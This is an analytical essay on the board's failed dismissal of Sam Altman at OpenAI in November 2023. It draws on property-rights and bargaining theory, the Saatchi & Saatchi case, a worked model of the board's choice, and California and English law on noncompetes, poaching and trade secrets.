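Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership as the right to keep others from using an asset. The owner of a machine or a client list, for example, decides who may use it. This gives owners some indirect control over people, because workers who need an asset will act partly in the interest of whoever can deny them access.

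In their example, a chef on a luxury yacht can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that a rich customer values at 240. The parties can't settle the price in advance, so the chef will have to bargain for his share later. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the customer to agree, and an equal three-way split gives him 80, which is less than the training cost. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef doesn't need this particular skipper. A two-way split then gives him 120, so he learns the cuisine.

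The example assumes that no other yacht is nearby. In November 2023, Altman's team could get most of what it needed at Microsoft, so the directors could not cut it off from those resources by shutting it out of OpenAI.

Hart and Moore doubt that authority means much in a firm with no assets except its people. Hart took this further in a 1995 book, which the blog post *high tech labour markets* (2010) summarises. Suppose one company buys another that consists entirely of human capital. If the workers own their phones and computers, they can announce that they have become a new firm. The buyer has paid for nothing unless some "glue" keeps the workers from leaving. OpenAI had several kinds of glue, including model weights, compute and unvested equity, but Microsoft could supply the first two and was at least discussing how to replace the third.

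This theory doesn't fully explain where power comes from when nobody owns an irreplaceable asset. Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, argue that it comes from controlling any scarce resource that production depends on, which may be one person's talent. Clients and colleagues used to working with that person would be much less productive without him, so he has some control over their work as well as his own, and none of this power belongs to the shareholders or directors.

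Rajan and Zingales add that easy access to capital helps such people leave, because they can buy their own copies of the old firm's assets. That was only partly true in AI in 2023, when chips were harder to get than money.

### Saatchi & Saatchi

The main example is a British advertising agency that Maurice and Charles Saatchi founded in the early 1970s and built through mergers into the largest in the world. By 1994 its shares had done badly for several years, and Maurice Saatchi, the chairman, proposed a generous package of share options for himself. According to *In Search of New Foundations* (Zingales, 2000), American fund managers who held 30% of the shares were furious. David Herro of Harris Associates, a Chicago investment firm, led the campaign against Saatchi.

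Saatchi lost his post after an eight-hour meeting on December 16, 1994. Zingales writes that shareholders had voted down the options at a general meeting. But in a letter of January 3, 1995, quoted in the book chapter *Conclusion*, Saatchi said that shareholders had taken no vote and that the directors had acted under the threat of an extraordinary meeting. He was not a neutral source, but press reports from the time also say that the board ousted him. He also complained that the directors had judged the loss of clients "a price worth paying". If that is accurate, they had at least considered that clients might follow him.

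About a month later, three senior executives resigned: Bill Muirhead, who ran the North American business; David Kershaw, who chaired the British one; and Jeremy Sinclair, the chief creative director, who was also acting chairman. The British newspaper The Independent reported that they had had enough of power politics by big shareholders. Chicago Booth's *The Governance of the New Enterprise* quotes one departing executive, who wrote, "I am not leaving the company. The company has left me." Hosking (1995), in *Great PR, Maurice, but there's life in Saatchi yet*, wrote that many more employees went to Saatchi's house in north London to talk about joining him.

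The Saatchi brothers and these executives started a rival agency, later called M&C Saatchi. Hotten reported that British Airways gave it a £60 million account and the Australian airline Qantas gave it one worth £40 million. British Airways owned a quarter of Qantas. The old agency also lost Mars, which had been spending more than $400 million a year through it, according to The Independent's *Mars to leave Saatchi*.

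Some employees followed Saatchi, but 40 who worked on the British Airways account reportedly agreed to stay, although he had asked them to join him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Rival Agency Is Next Chapter In the Saatchi Saga*.

Zingales says that "much of the firm broke off" and that the departures severely damaged what remained. The accounts are more mixed. The parent company, renamed Cordiant, lost £22.6 million before tax in 1995, after a profit of £32.4 million the year before. The Media Leader's *Cordiant Losses Slide To £22m* reports that it lost clients who had brought in £40 million a year, and that its revenue grew by 2.1% while competitors' grew by 9.4%. But the loss included £20.3 million of exceptional operating costs and £30.3 million from disposals. Design Week's *Cordiant posts loss* reports that trading profit rose from £44.5 million to £48.6 million.

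The main agency remained Britain's largest, and its billings rose by 5% in the year to September 1995, according to Marketing Week's *Tempestuous times fail to knock Saatchi from top agency position* (1995). The lost accounts had been worth about £149 million, but some of that spending probably still counted toward the year's total. Cordiant's chief executive told shareholders that defecting clients had represented about 6% of its revenue and that new business had replaced roughly half of that 6%, according to The Independent's *Pay-offs hamper Cordiant*. More than 400 people lost their jobs. Dr Russell, who defended Saatchi's removal, told The Independent that the British Airways account had been losing money anyway.

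The dismissal therefore succeeded in removing Saatchi, though it did the company great harm. It seems to have failed as a punishment, because he was soon running a new agency with some of his old colleagues and clients, and Cordiant paid him and other departing executives £3.1 million in a legal settlement.

OpenAI's directors were in a weaker position than Saatchi's. Maurice Saatchi had to set up a new agency after he left, and people followed him in small groups over several weeks. OpenAI's directors risked losing nearly the whole staff at once to Microsoft, which already had the money and compute.

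Rajan and Zingales think the agency's directors should have acted years earlier by deciding who reported to whom and which executives dealt with which clients. Rajan (2012) argued that outside investors get real control only once an entrepreneur has made the people in the firm replaceable, including herself. In November 2023, Altman's staff still did not see him as replaceable.

### When an outside option changes a bargain

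OpenAI's directors were bargaining with Altman as well as judging him. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of bargaining theory, sets out a precise result about outside options.

Suppose two people take turns making offers on how to divide 100, and each round of delay makes any deal worth 10% less to both. The person who goes first can't demand everything, because the other could refuse and make the next offer. In Ariel Rubinstein's solution, the first person keeps about 53 and offers 47. The other accepts, because getting 53 a round later would be worth only 47 now. As the rounds get shorter, the split approaches 50–50.

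Now suppose one of them has a job offer worth 30. The split remains 50–50, because he can get 50 by staying, so his threat to leave is not credible and the other person can ignore it. A common method instead gives him the 30 plus half of the remaining 70, for a total of 65.

An offer worth 70 does change the bargain. He would take it, so the other person has to give him 70 to keep him. She has no reason to give him more, so he gets 70, not the 85 that the common method predicts. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested both predictions and found that the one based on credible threats performed well by comparison.

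The theory implies that Microsoft's job offer to Altman should have done little to improve his terms, since he seems to have preferred returning to OpenAI. The offer to his staff mattered more, because it weakened the directors' outside option. On Sunday they could still run OpenAI under Shear without a deal with Altman, and they chose to do so. By Monday night, 97% of the staff had threatened to leave, and running OpenAI without Altman looked much less attractive.

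When neither side has a better alternative to a deal, the terms depend on how patient each side is, and in bargaining models more patience always helps. If each side loses a fixed amount per round, the one that loses less gets everything or nearly everything. OpenAI's customers were already approaching its competitors, while Nadella was still willing to bring Altman to Microsoft. But delay also damaged the company Altman wanted to return to, which may have helped the directors win concessions.

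Talks can fail because one side walks out, because the two argue indefinitely, or because an outside event ends them, such as researchers accepting jobs at Google before anyone reaches a deal. Each kind of failure has different consequences. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, show that impatience and the fear that an outside event will end the talks are separate reasons to settle, and OpenAI's directors had both.

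The result about outside options also holds less generally than the example suggests, because it assumes that a person can leave only after refusing an offer. If he can also leave after the other side refuses his offer, he can present that offer as final. The model then has several possible outcomes, depending on whether the other side believes him. With three parties who are patient enough, any division is possible. OpenAI's crisis involved at least the directors, Altman, the staff and Microsoft, so the theory can help identify which threats should have mattered but cannot predict the terms of the deal.

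### The board's choice: a worked illustration

A mission board isn't dividing a sum of money. It has to decide whether dismissing the chief executive would serve its purpose better than keeping him. Suppose the directors can put a number on how well each outcome serves the mission:

- *k* is the value if the incumbent stays.
- *q* is the value if a successor takes over and the whole team remains.
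- *d* is the value if the whole team works at the destination firm.
- *f* is the share of the organisation's capability that moves there.

Dismissal is the better choice if

(1 − *f*)*q* + *fd* > *k*

The first term is what the successor can do with the people who stay, and the second is what those who leave do for the mission at their new employer.

With the invented values *q* = 1, *k* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.2, the directors think a successor would be much better than the incumbent and that the team would do the mission little good at the destination firm. If nobody leaves, dismissal is worth 1. If 30% of the capability moves, dismissal is worth 0.76, still better than keeping the incumbent. At 50% it is worth 0.6, the same as keeping him, and beyond that the directors would do better to keep him.

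In general, dismissal fails once *f* exceeds (*q* − *k*) ÷ (*q* − *d*). Changing one value at a time shows what affects the limit.

| Values | Share of capability the board can afford to lose |
|---|---|
| *q* = 1, *k* = 0.6, *d* = 0.2 | 50% |
| Weaker successor: *q* = 0.8 | 33% |
| Incumbent accepts better oversight: *k* = 0.7 | 38% |
| Team does harm at the destination firm: *d* = −0.2 | 33% |
| Team does more good there than under the incumbent now: *d* = 0.7 | Any amount |

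In the last case, *d* is greater than *k*, so the dismissal helps the mission even if everyone leaves.

The directors didn't know how many people would leave. Suppose either the threat to leave is a bluff and everyone stays, or it is real and 97% of the capability leaves. If it is real, dismissal is worth only about 0.22. The directors should then back down if they think the threat is more than about 52% likely to be real.

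However, the share of capability lost can differ from the share of staff who leave. If a third of the staff leave and take a third of the capability with them, dismissal is still worth about 0.73. If that third includes most of the senior researchers and accounts for 60% of the capability, dismissal is worth 0.52 and fails.

The same directors could reasonably have reached opposite conclusions on Thursday and the following Tuesday without changing their opinion of Altman. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly about the dismissal. On Thursday, *f* looked close to zero, and removing Altman would have seemed a clear improvement. The letter raised the board's estimate of *f*, and the difficulty of finding a successor probably lowered its estimate of *q*.

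The formula probably makes dismissal look better than it is. It assumes that losing half the capability halves what a successor can achieve, but Rajan and Zingales emphasise that people who work together depend on one another. If the remaining team's value is proportional to the square of the share that stays, the limit in the original example drops from 50% to about 26%.

### Destruction and relocation

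In their letter, the staff reported a remark that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The remark makes more sense from a member of a board whose duty is to a mission than from an ordinary company director, who would sound reckless saying it. Such a board member could believe that a company pursuing advanced AI under a leader she didn't trust was worse for humanity than no company at all.

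In the illustration, destruction means that the team scatters and much of its work stops. If the directors value that outcome at 0.65, just above the 0.6 for keeping the incumbent, dismissal is still the better choice however many people resign. Even with 97% of the capability gone, it is worth 0.66. The remark may have been a weaker claim than this, since an outcome can be consistent with a mission without being the best available.

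Microsoft's offer meant the team might not scatter. If the same 97% goes to a destination firm where *d* is 0.2, dismissal is worth 0.22, and the directors should give in. A director could therefore have meant the remark and still agreed to Altman's return two days later. This fits Toner's account of the offer's effect.

Sarah Kreps, who directed Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press at the time, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that if OpenAI's "brain trust" went to Microsoft, "these impressive tools will be coming out of Microsoft." Altman's removal might then move the fast commercial development of AI from OpenAI to Microsoft without slowing it.

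If OpenAI had collapsed and its researchers had scattered, they would have gone to Google, Meta and various startups, and most would have carried on with similar work. A director who expected that would have valued OpenAI's destruction much less, perhaps only slightly more than a staff move to Microsoft. The case for accepting collapse depends on how much the disruption would have slowed the work, which nobody could know.

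The directors could also have been too pessimistic about Microsoft. Nadella could have dismissed Altman from Microsoft and still controlled the compute. In that sense Microsoft would have had more enforcement power over Altman than OpenAI's board did. But it would have used that power for its shareholders, so directors who wanted closer oversight of Altman on behalf of the mission probably put *d* below *k*.

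### Deterrence before any breach

A board's power to dismiss is useful mainly because it can influence an executive even if the board never uses it. Hart and Moore discuss the old puzzle of why an employer has more authority over a worker than a shopper has over a grocer, when the shopper can also "fire" the grocer by going to another shop. They answer that the grocer's future livelihood depends on whoever controls the assets he works with, and much less on any one customer. An employer therefore loses this advantage when the worker can easily find similar assets elsewhere.

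The expected penalty for a breach is the chance of dismissal multiplied by the gap in value between the executive's job and his outside option. Suppose his job is worth 100 to him, his outside option is worth 20, and a breach carries a 50% chance of dismissal. The expected penalty is 40, so he has reason to avoid any breach that would gain him less than 40. If his outside option improves to 90, the expected penalty falls to 5.

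The chance of dismissal is likely to fall too, because the directors know that he could take the team with him. If that chance drops to 10%, the penalty is only 1. If he would be better off elsewhere, the formula gives a negative penalty.

The worked illustration shows how much misconduct a board might have to tolerate. If nobody would follow the incumbent, the directors gain by replacing him as soon as his value to the mission falls below the successor's value of 1. If half the capability would follow him to the destination firm, dismissal makes sense only once his value falls below 0.6, and if 97% would follow him, below about 0.22. This holds even if he threatens no one and no company has made him an offer, as long as the directors expect that one would.

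A board that is willing to dismiss an executive only for something very serious may let each lesser incident pass, even if together they do a lot of harm. This could be a particular problem when the complaint is about a pattern of behaviour, as it was with Altman.

Hart and Moore, in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, found a similar limit in lending. An entrepreneur cannot commit himself never to quit a project, so the most he can credibly promise to repay is the amount beyond which he would do better to quit. An executive's promise to put a mission ahead of profit is somewhat like such a debt, because the board can enforce it only until he would do better to leave than to keep it. The comparison isn't exact, since an executive may keep the promise simply because he believes in the mission.

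None of this shows that Altman calculated his chances in this way, and dismissal would still have cost him the job he preferred.

### Reputation, repeated dealings and uncertain values

A dismissal can hurt an executive in ways the formula leaves out. If the board gives convincing evidence that he was dishonest, other employers and investors may trust him less, which worsens his outside option. Zingales illustrates how strong reputational pressure can be with the example of Robert Monks, an activist investor who lost a shareholder vote at the American retailer Sears. Monks then paid for a full-page advertisement in *The Wall Street Journal* that named the company's directors and called them "non-performing assets", and they adopted all the changes he wanted. OpenAI's directors made little use of this pressure because they gave no examples of what Altman had done.

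The effect also depends on who hears the criticism. Herro called Maurice Saatchi a "brilliant ad-man" who lacked business sense, according to The Independent. That might have put off an investor, but British Airways was looking for someone to handle its advertising.

The illustration also treats the dismissal as a single decision, but boards and executives deal with each other repeatedly. If directors take an executive back under pressure, he and his successors will expect them to do it again. That makes future breaches less risky for executives and lowers the value of reinstating him. A board might therefore be right to stand by a dismissal even when it looks like a mistake in the short term. This argument was weaker for OpenAI's four directors, because most of them would have to leave the board under any likely deal and so could not benefit from a reputation for firmness.

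Besides avoiding the $25 billion it might have had to spend, Microsoft had a reputational reason to prefer Altman's return to OpenAI. If a company hires away a partner's staff, later partners may be more guarded about sharing their technology and people.

Finally, the directors had to guess every value in the formula, and their guesses could differ. Suppose one director puts the incumbent's value at 0.6 and another, who trusts him less, puts it at 0.3. With the other values unchanged, the first should give in once more than half the capability would leave, and the second only once more than about 88% would. The staff could persuade the directors one at a time, and by Monday morning they had persuaded Sutskever.

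## What the law lets a board prevent

A board might try to use the law to worsen a dismissed executive's outside option, either by keeping him and his colleagues from joining competitors or by stopping other companies from hiring them. OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, and California law gives employers unusually little help with either.

### Noncompete agreements in California

A noncompete agreement bars a departing worker from joining or starting a competitor for a time. California has refused to enforce most of these agreements since 1872. Section 16600 of the California Business and Professions Code (2024) voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions.

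The California Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). A tax manager had agreed not to work for certain clients of his accounting firm for limited periods after he left. The court refused to make an exception for narrow or reasonable restrictions on employees, as it later recounted in *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc.* (2020).

An employer also can't use a financial penalty to stop employees from joining a competitor. In a 1965 case that *Ixchel* describes, the court struck down a term that took away a retired employee's pension if he worked for a competitor. By the same reasoning, OpenAI probably could not have made employees forfeit vested equity for joining Microsoft. It could have let unvested equity lapse when they resigned, because they would have lost it wherever they went next.

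Two state laws that took effect on January 1, 2024, six weeks after Altman's dismissal, added penalties. Employers had continued to put void noncompete clauses in their contracts, and workers who didn't know the law might obey them. California's attorney general estimated that about 45% of businesses in the state still used such clauses, according to *Contracts in restraint of trade* (2023), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1076, one of the two bills. AB 1076 made it unlawful to include a noncompete clause in an employment contract unless an exception applies, and gave employers until February 14, 2024 to tell affected workers that their clauses were void. An employer that fails to do so may face civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AB 1076 and Noncompete Agreements* (2023).

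The other law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023), makes void agreements unenforceable wherever the parties signed them. Workers can sue an employer that tries to enforce one, and can recover their legal costs if they win. Section 16600 as published in 2026 still includes the 2023 amendment. A California board that threatened a dismissed executive with a noncompete agreement today would have no valid claim, and the executive might be able to sue the company.

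The main exception covers people who sell a business. A buyer who pays for a company's goodwill can require the seller not to compete with the company. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide to California employment law, describes a property developer who combined his companies into one, sold half of it and stayed on as chief executive. Four years later the company dismissed him for cause, and he began soliciting its customers for a new business. In 2022 a California appeal court enforced his promise not to solicit them.

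Altman had no direct equity in OpenAI to sell, so the board could not have used this exception against him. Employees sold some of their equity in tender offers, but a promise not to compete tied to those sales would be hard to defend, because they were selling small interests to outside investors and had no business of their own to transfer. Seyfarth Shaw also describes a case in which the court rejected a noncompete clause in a seller's employment agreement because the clause was not designed to protect the goodwill of the company he had sold.

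### The federal rule and the United Kingdom

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, tried to ban most noncompete agreements across the United States. It proposed a rule in January 2023 and adopted it in May 2024, but a federal court in Texas blocked it nationwide two weeks before it was due to take effect. The FTC dropped its appeals in September 2025 and formally removed the rule on February 12, 2026, according to its *Regulatory Agenda*. It now challenges individual employers' agreements instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Rule Abandoned* (2025). The rule's failure made little difference in California, which already had a stricter one, but it left employers in many other states free to use noncompete agreements.

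English law still follows the approach that California abandoned in 1872. A court will enforce a noncompete agreement that protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than necessary. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the UK Supreme Court upheld a six-month restriction on a senior executive recruiter after deleting two words that made it too broad. In November 2025, the British government published options for reform, including a ban.

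Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, had noncompete agreements of up to a year with some of its British staff, and paid them while they waited. Google said it used such agreements selectively. A year away from frontier research sets a researcher back even on full pay, because much of what they know will be out of date by the end of it.

A London board could therefore keep a dismissed executive out of a competitor for months, which OpenAI's board could not. But under a 1909 decision of the House of Lords, *General Billposting v Atkinson*, an employer that dismisses someone in breach of contract generally loses the right to enforce the contract's restrictions. If a board breached the contract by dismissing an executive in a hurry, he could be free to join a competitor at once.

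### Duties that end with the job

California law restrains executives much more while they are still in office. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the California Supreme Court considered the conduct of Glen, the president of a legal publisher, who was arranging to join a competitor, Bender. In December 1961 Glen brought 56 index cards to a meeting in Carmel, each listing the name and salary of one of his company's editors. He and two colleagues used them to decide whom Bender should recruit and how much it should offer. When Gosnell came to see him about the risk of a raid on the staff, Glen had also assured him that he would be the first to know of one. Glen resigned on December 15 with 16 others.

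The court held that Glen's conduct as a whole breached his duty to the company. He had misled Gosnell, disclosed confidential salaries and helped a competitor hire the staff he managed. But the court also held that an officer may prepare to compete before he resigns, and doesn't have to tell the company unless his silence would harm it.

The judges relied partly on *Guth v. Loft*, the leading Delaware case on officers' loyalty. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law would normally govern its officers' duties, and a Delaware court would start from similar principles.

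If Altman had organised his colleagues' move to Microsoft while he was chief executive, OpenAI might have had a strong claim against him, and perhaps against Microsoft for helping him. But the first known messages about the plan date from Saturday, the day after his dismissal. The board had removed him as both an officer and a director, which ended the duties that would have limited his freedom to recruit OpenAI's staff. He still had to keep the company's secrets and honour any valid promises in his contract.

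Some of the people who dealt with Microsoft during the crisis were still OpenAI executives. Because disclosing salaries counted against Glen, a board could have asked whether Lightcap, the chief operating officer, breached his duties by sending Nadella his estimate of what the staff's equity would cost. Lightcap would have had a reasonable answer, because Glen had already agreed to join a competitor, whereas Lightcap was one of many executives trying to bring Altman back to OpenAI, and Microsoft was OpenAI's partner. No court has considered the question, and the board that reinstated Altman had little reason to raise it.

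### Hiring another company's employees

Most employees in California work at will, meaning either side can end the job at any time. In *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), the California Supreme Court established when an employer can sue someone for hiring such employees away.

Two lawyers, Daniel Hanlon and Colin Greene, left an immigration law firm without notice in June 1999 and started their own. Nine employees left the old firm over the next 60 days, and six of them joined the new one. The court held that a company is not liable merely for making a job offer that leads an at-will employee to resign. The former employer must prove that the company induced the employee to leave through an independently wrongful act, meaning one that a statute, regulation or other legal standard forbids.

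Hanlon and Greene lost under this test because they had done much more than offer jobs. They had printed contact details for 2,200 clients from a password-protected database, and Greene had erased many of the firm's computer files. The court upheld an award of $20,009 for the firm's cost of replacing staff.

This rule protects the central part of Microsoft's offer. If OpenAI's staff worked at will, Nadella and Scott could promise them jobs at matching pay, even if they knew that hundreds might resign as a result. The test is the same however many people leave, although a court might look harder for wrongdoing when a whole company is about to go. The rule is settled law. In *Ixchel*, the court confirmed it and extended it to other contracts that a party can end at will.

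OpenAI would have had a better case if Microsoft had broken its contract with OpenAI to drive the staff out. *Reeves* discusses a 1944 case, *Buxbom v. Smith*, in which a businessman persuaded a distributor to build up a workforce for him and became its only customer. He then broke their contract, which left the distributor without enough work to keep its employees, and hired them himself. The court held him liable for taking the employees because he had used the breach to do it.

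Microsoft's position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider was somewhat similar. If Microsoft had cut off computing power it was bound to supply, in order to force researchers to follow Altman, OpenAI could have cited *Buxbom*. There is no evidence that Microsoft did this. The argument would have been much weaker if Microsoft had only declined to provide more than it had promised, because it would not have broken a contract.

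A successful claim would also have come too late to help the four directors, who had only days. The lawyers in *Reeves* left in 1999, the trial began in 2001 and the final judgment came in 2004. Damages might have compensated OpenAI for some of its losses, but would not have brought the researchers back.

### Trade secrets

A departing employee may not take or use the employer's trade secrets. In *Diodes, Inc. v. Franzen* (1968), the California Court of Appeal confirmed that this duty continues after directors, officers and employees leave. California protects information that has economic value because others don't know it, as long as the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. OpenAI's model weights and unpublished training methods would probably qualify.

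Trade-secret law would have been a serious obstacle if Altman's team had gone to Google or started a company. Researchers would have had to solve familiar problems without using OpenAI's confidential solutions, and it is hard to prove where an idea came from. They would have had more freedom at Microsoft, because Microsoft's licence already covered much of OpenAI's technology. OpenAI could have objected to any use beyond the licence, and the two companies might have spent years arguing over what it covered.

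OpenAI later faced a trade-secrets claim itself when xAI, Musk's AI company, sued it in September 2025 for allegedly obtaining secrets through former xAI employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. She wrote that xAI had shown no misconduct by OpenAI and had instead pointed to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) adds that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced the theft or that the employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI.

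The revised complaint focused on Xuechen Li, an engineer who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed it permanently on June 15, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026), she reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that a different rule could make them liable whenever they did. xAI's separate case against Li, who denies wrongdoing, was still active then.

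Lin's decisions do not bind other judges, but they show that an employer can do little if it can prove only that many people left together. It also needs evidence of particular secrets and of what the new employer did to get them. OpenAI's directors would have had no such evidence against Microsoft in November 2023, because nobody from OpenAI had started work there.

### Promises not to recruit colleagues

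A board might instead ask executives to promise in advance that they won't recruit their former colleagues. Such a promise leaves the executive free to work wherever he likes, and a California appeal court accepted one in *Loral v. Moyes* (1985). The court reasoned that the colleagues could still apply to the executive's new company and lost only "the option of being contacted by him first."

A court today may well reject the same promise. The *Loral* court read section 16600 as allowing reasonable, limited restrictions, but the California Supreme Court rejected that reading for employee noncompete agreements in *Edwards*. In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare* (2018), another appeal court struck down a promise by recruiters not to solicit their former employer's staff, and doubted that *Loral* was still good law. The 2024 changes don't clearly settle the matter. Greenberg Traurig said that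 the duty to notify workers appears to cover only noncompete agreements, and that it was unclear whether courts would extend it to promises not to solicit.

Even an enforceable promise not to recruit its employees would have done little for OpenAI. Many employees contacted Altman and Brockman first, which *Loral* would have allowed. Nadella and Scott then made the offers publicly on Microsoft's behalf, so OpenAI would have needed a promise from Microsoft to stop those offers.

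### A no-hire covenant with a compute partner

A no-hire covenant is a promise by one company not to hire another's employees. If Microsoft had given OpenAI a valid one, its offer to hire the whole staff would have breached it, and the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft would have been less believable. There is no sign that Microsoft had made such a promise in 2023. Whether California courts would enforce one is the least certain of the legal questions in this section.

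The closest precedent is *VL Systems, Inc. v. Unisen, Inc.* (2007), a California Court of Appeal case about a much smaller deal. A computer consulting firm had agreed to do about 16 hours of work for a maker of exercise equipment. The contract barred the customer from hiring any of the firm's consultants for a year afterward and required it to pay 60% of the person's annual salary if it did. The customer then hired one of the firm's engineers, who had answered an online advertisement. He had joined the firm after the customer's project ended and had never worked on it. The firm billed the customer $60,000.

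The consulting firm argued that the clause didn't stop anyone from changing jobs, since the customer could hire whomever it liked and pay the fee. The court disagreed because a customer facing a $60,000 bill would probably choose another applicant. It also objected that the clause restricted employees who had never agreed to it. But the judges limited their decision to this contract and suggested that a narrower clause against soliciting employees who had worked for the customer "might pass muster."

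*Ixchel* gives supporters of no-hire covenants a better argument. The drug company Forward had agreed with Biogen to stop collaborating with Ixchel, another drug developer. Ixchel claimed that section 16600 automatically voided the agreement. The California Supreme Court held that section 16600 applies to contracts between businesses, but that courts should judge restraints on business dealings under a rule of reason. Under that rule, a court decides whether the restraint harms competition more than it helps, given its purpose, its effects and the nature of the business.

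OpenAI could have argued that a covenant with Microsoft would help competition. Microsoft had the right to place its own employees inside OpenAI, where they could easily see whom to recruit. A company in OpenAI's position might share less with a partner that could hire away its researchers, and the partnership might then produce worse products. But Microsoft was one of very few companies with enough compute for these researchers to continue their work. Preventing it from hiring them would have reduced their choice of employer and their bargaining power over pay.

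A no-hire covenant is a contract between businesses, but it restrains workers. *Ixchel* left the strict rule for employee noncompete agreements in place, and the contract in that case did not restrict anyone's choice of job. The 2024 amendment also added that section 16600 is not limited to contracts that the restrained person has signed. Seyfarth Shaw reads this as confirming that the ban covers agreements between companies. An article in the National Law Review argues that the new ban on noncompete clauses applies only to employment contracts and contexts, and that reasonable restraints between businesses remain lawful.

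Seyfarth Shaw's reading seems stronger for a covenant that covers a company's whole staff. The amendment would have little purpose if employers could restrict workers through agreements with each other, and *VL Systems* had already rejected such an agreement. A covenant that only bars Microsoft from soliciting people who work directly on the partnership, for a limited time, would have a better chance of being upheld. But Microsoft could still hire anyone who applied, and in November 2023 OpenAI's staff were looking for somewhere else to work.

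A company may also face a penalty for entering into a void no-hire covenant. Senate Bill 699 makes it a civil violation for an employer to enter into a contract that is void under this part of the code. Its wording isn't limited to contracts with employees, so workers could argue that it covers such a covenant. That argument is untested, but a board would have to consider it.

A covenant must also satisfy antitrust law. Two companies generally break federal law if they agree not to hire each other's workers and no legitimate collaboration needs the agreement, whatever its effects. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies over promises not to approach one another's employees, and all six settled. Courts are more lenient towards promises that support a real joint project. In *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), the federal appeals court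 for the western states applied the rule of reason to a staffing agency's promise not to solicit the employees of another agency it was working with. The court upheld the lower court's judgment for the agency that had required the promise.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a real joint project, so a limited covenant would probably have received this more lenient treatment. But a covenant can satisfy federal antitrust law and still be void under section 16600.

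### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit produced no ruling on whether Microsoft's offer was lawful. He claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided the breach. His lawyers cited Microsoft's part in Altman's return as further evidence that OpenAI's leaders no longer served the charity's mission, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

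On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft, and Musk said he would appeal.

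OpenAI, whose staff Microsoft was offering to employ, would have been the more natural party to sue over the hiring offer itself. The four directors could have authorised a suit, but they gave up control within two days of Nadella's announcement, and the new board had little reason to sue OpenAI's main supplier of compute.

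## Dismissals and outside options at other companies

Many American states enforce the noncompete agreements that California voids, and some have changed how strictly they do so. When a state becomes stricter, chief executives there lose part of their outside option, regardless of their performance. Economists have used these changes to test whether boards then dismiss more chief executives.

### Chief executives with noncompete agreements

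Lin, Peters and Seo (2022), in *Enforceability of Noncompetition Agreements and Forced Turnovers of Chief Executive Officers*, used the fact that states changed their rules on these agreements in different years. They found that stricter enforcement made boards more likely to force out a chief executive and made that decision depend more on the company's performance.

Both effects were stronger in industries where competitors were likely to poach executives and at companies that faced serious threats in their product markets. This suggests that boards had been keeping some poorly performing executives because they worried about where those executives would go next. Investors also reacted better to news of a change in leadership once enforcement was stricter, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that boards were making better decisions.

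Kini, Williams and Yin (2021), in *CEO Noncompete Agreements, Job Risk, and Compensation*, examined chief executives' employment contracts. Ryan Williams described the work at a government workshop, recorded in the FTC's *Non-Competes in the Workplace* (2020). Research assistants spent about two years reading the contracts that 1,500 large public companies had disclosed over 22 years. This produced about 17,000 yearly observations of chief executives with contracts. About half of the chief executives had no formal employment contract.

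Kini and colleagues found that boards were more likely to fire a chief executive for poor performance if he had signed a noncompete agreement. Williams said this partly explains why boards fire chief executives less often than theory predicts, an old puzzle in finance. Williams said "there's more leash when there's not a non-compete" because a company that fires a mediocre chief executive may end up worse off if he takes its secrets to a competitor.

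The effect appeared mainly in states where noncompete agreements still bind fired executives. That supports Williams's explanation, because an agreement that lapses on dismissal does not protect the board after it fires an executive.

Kini and colleagues found that noncompete agreements were more common where a company had more to lose from an executive's departure, and less common where the executive had more to lose from being restricted. A board that insists on a noncompete agreement may also be stricter in general, in which case it would fire more executives with or without one. To deal with this problem, the researchers used changes in state law, which don't depend on how strict a board is.

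Noncompete clauses are common in chief executives' contracts. *An Empirical Analysis of Noncompetition Clauses and Other Restrictive Postemployment Covenants*, by Bishara, Martin and Thomas (2015), examined 874 such contracts that public companies signed between 1996 and 2010, and found a noncompete clause in 80% of them. Most of the clauses lasted one or two years. 89% barred the executive from working for a competitor, but only 25% barred financing one.

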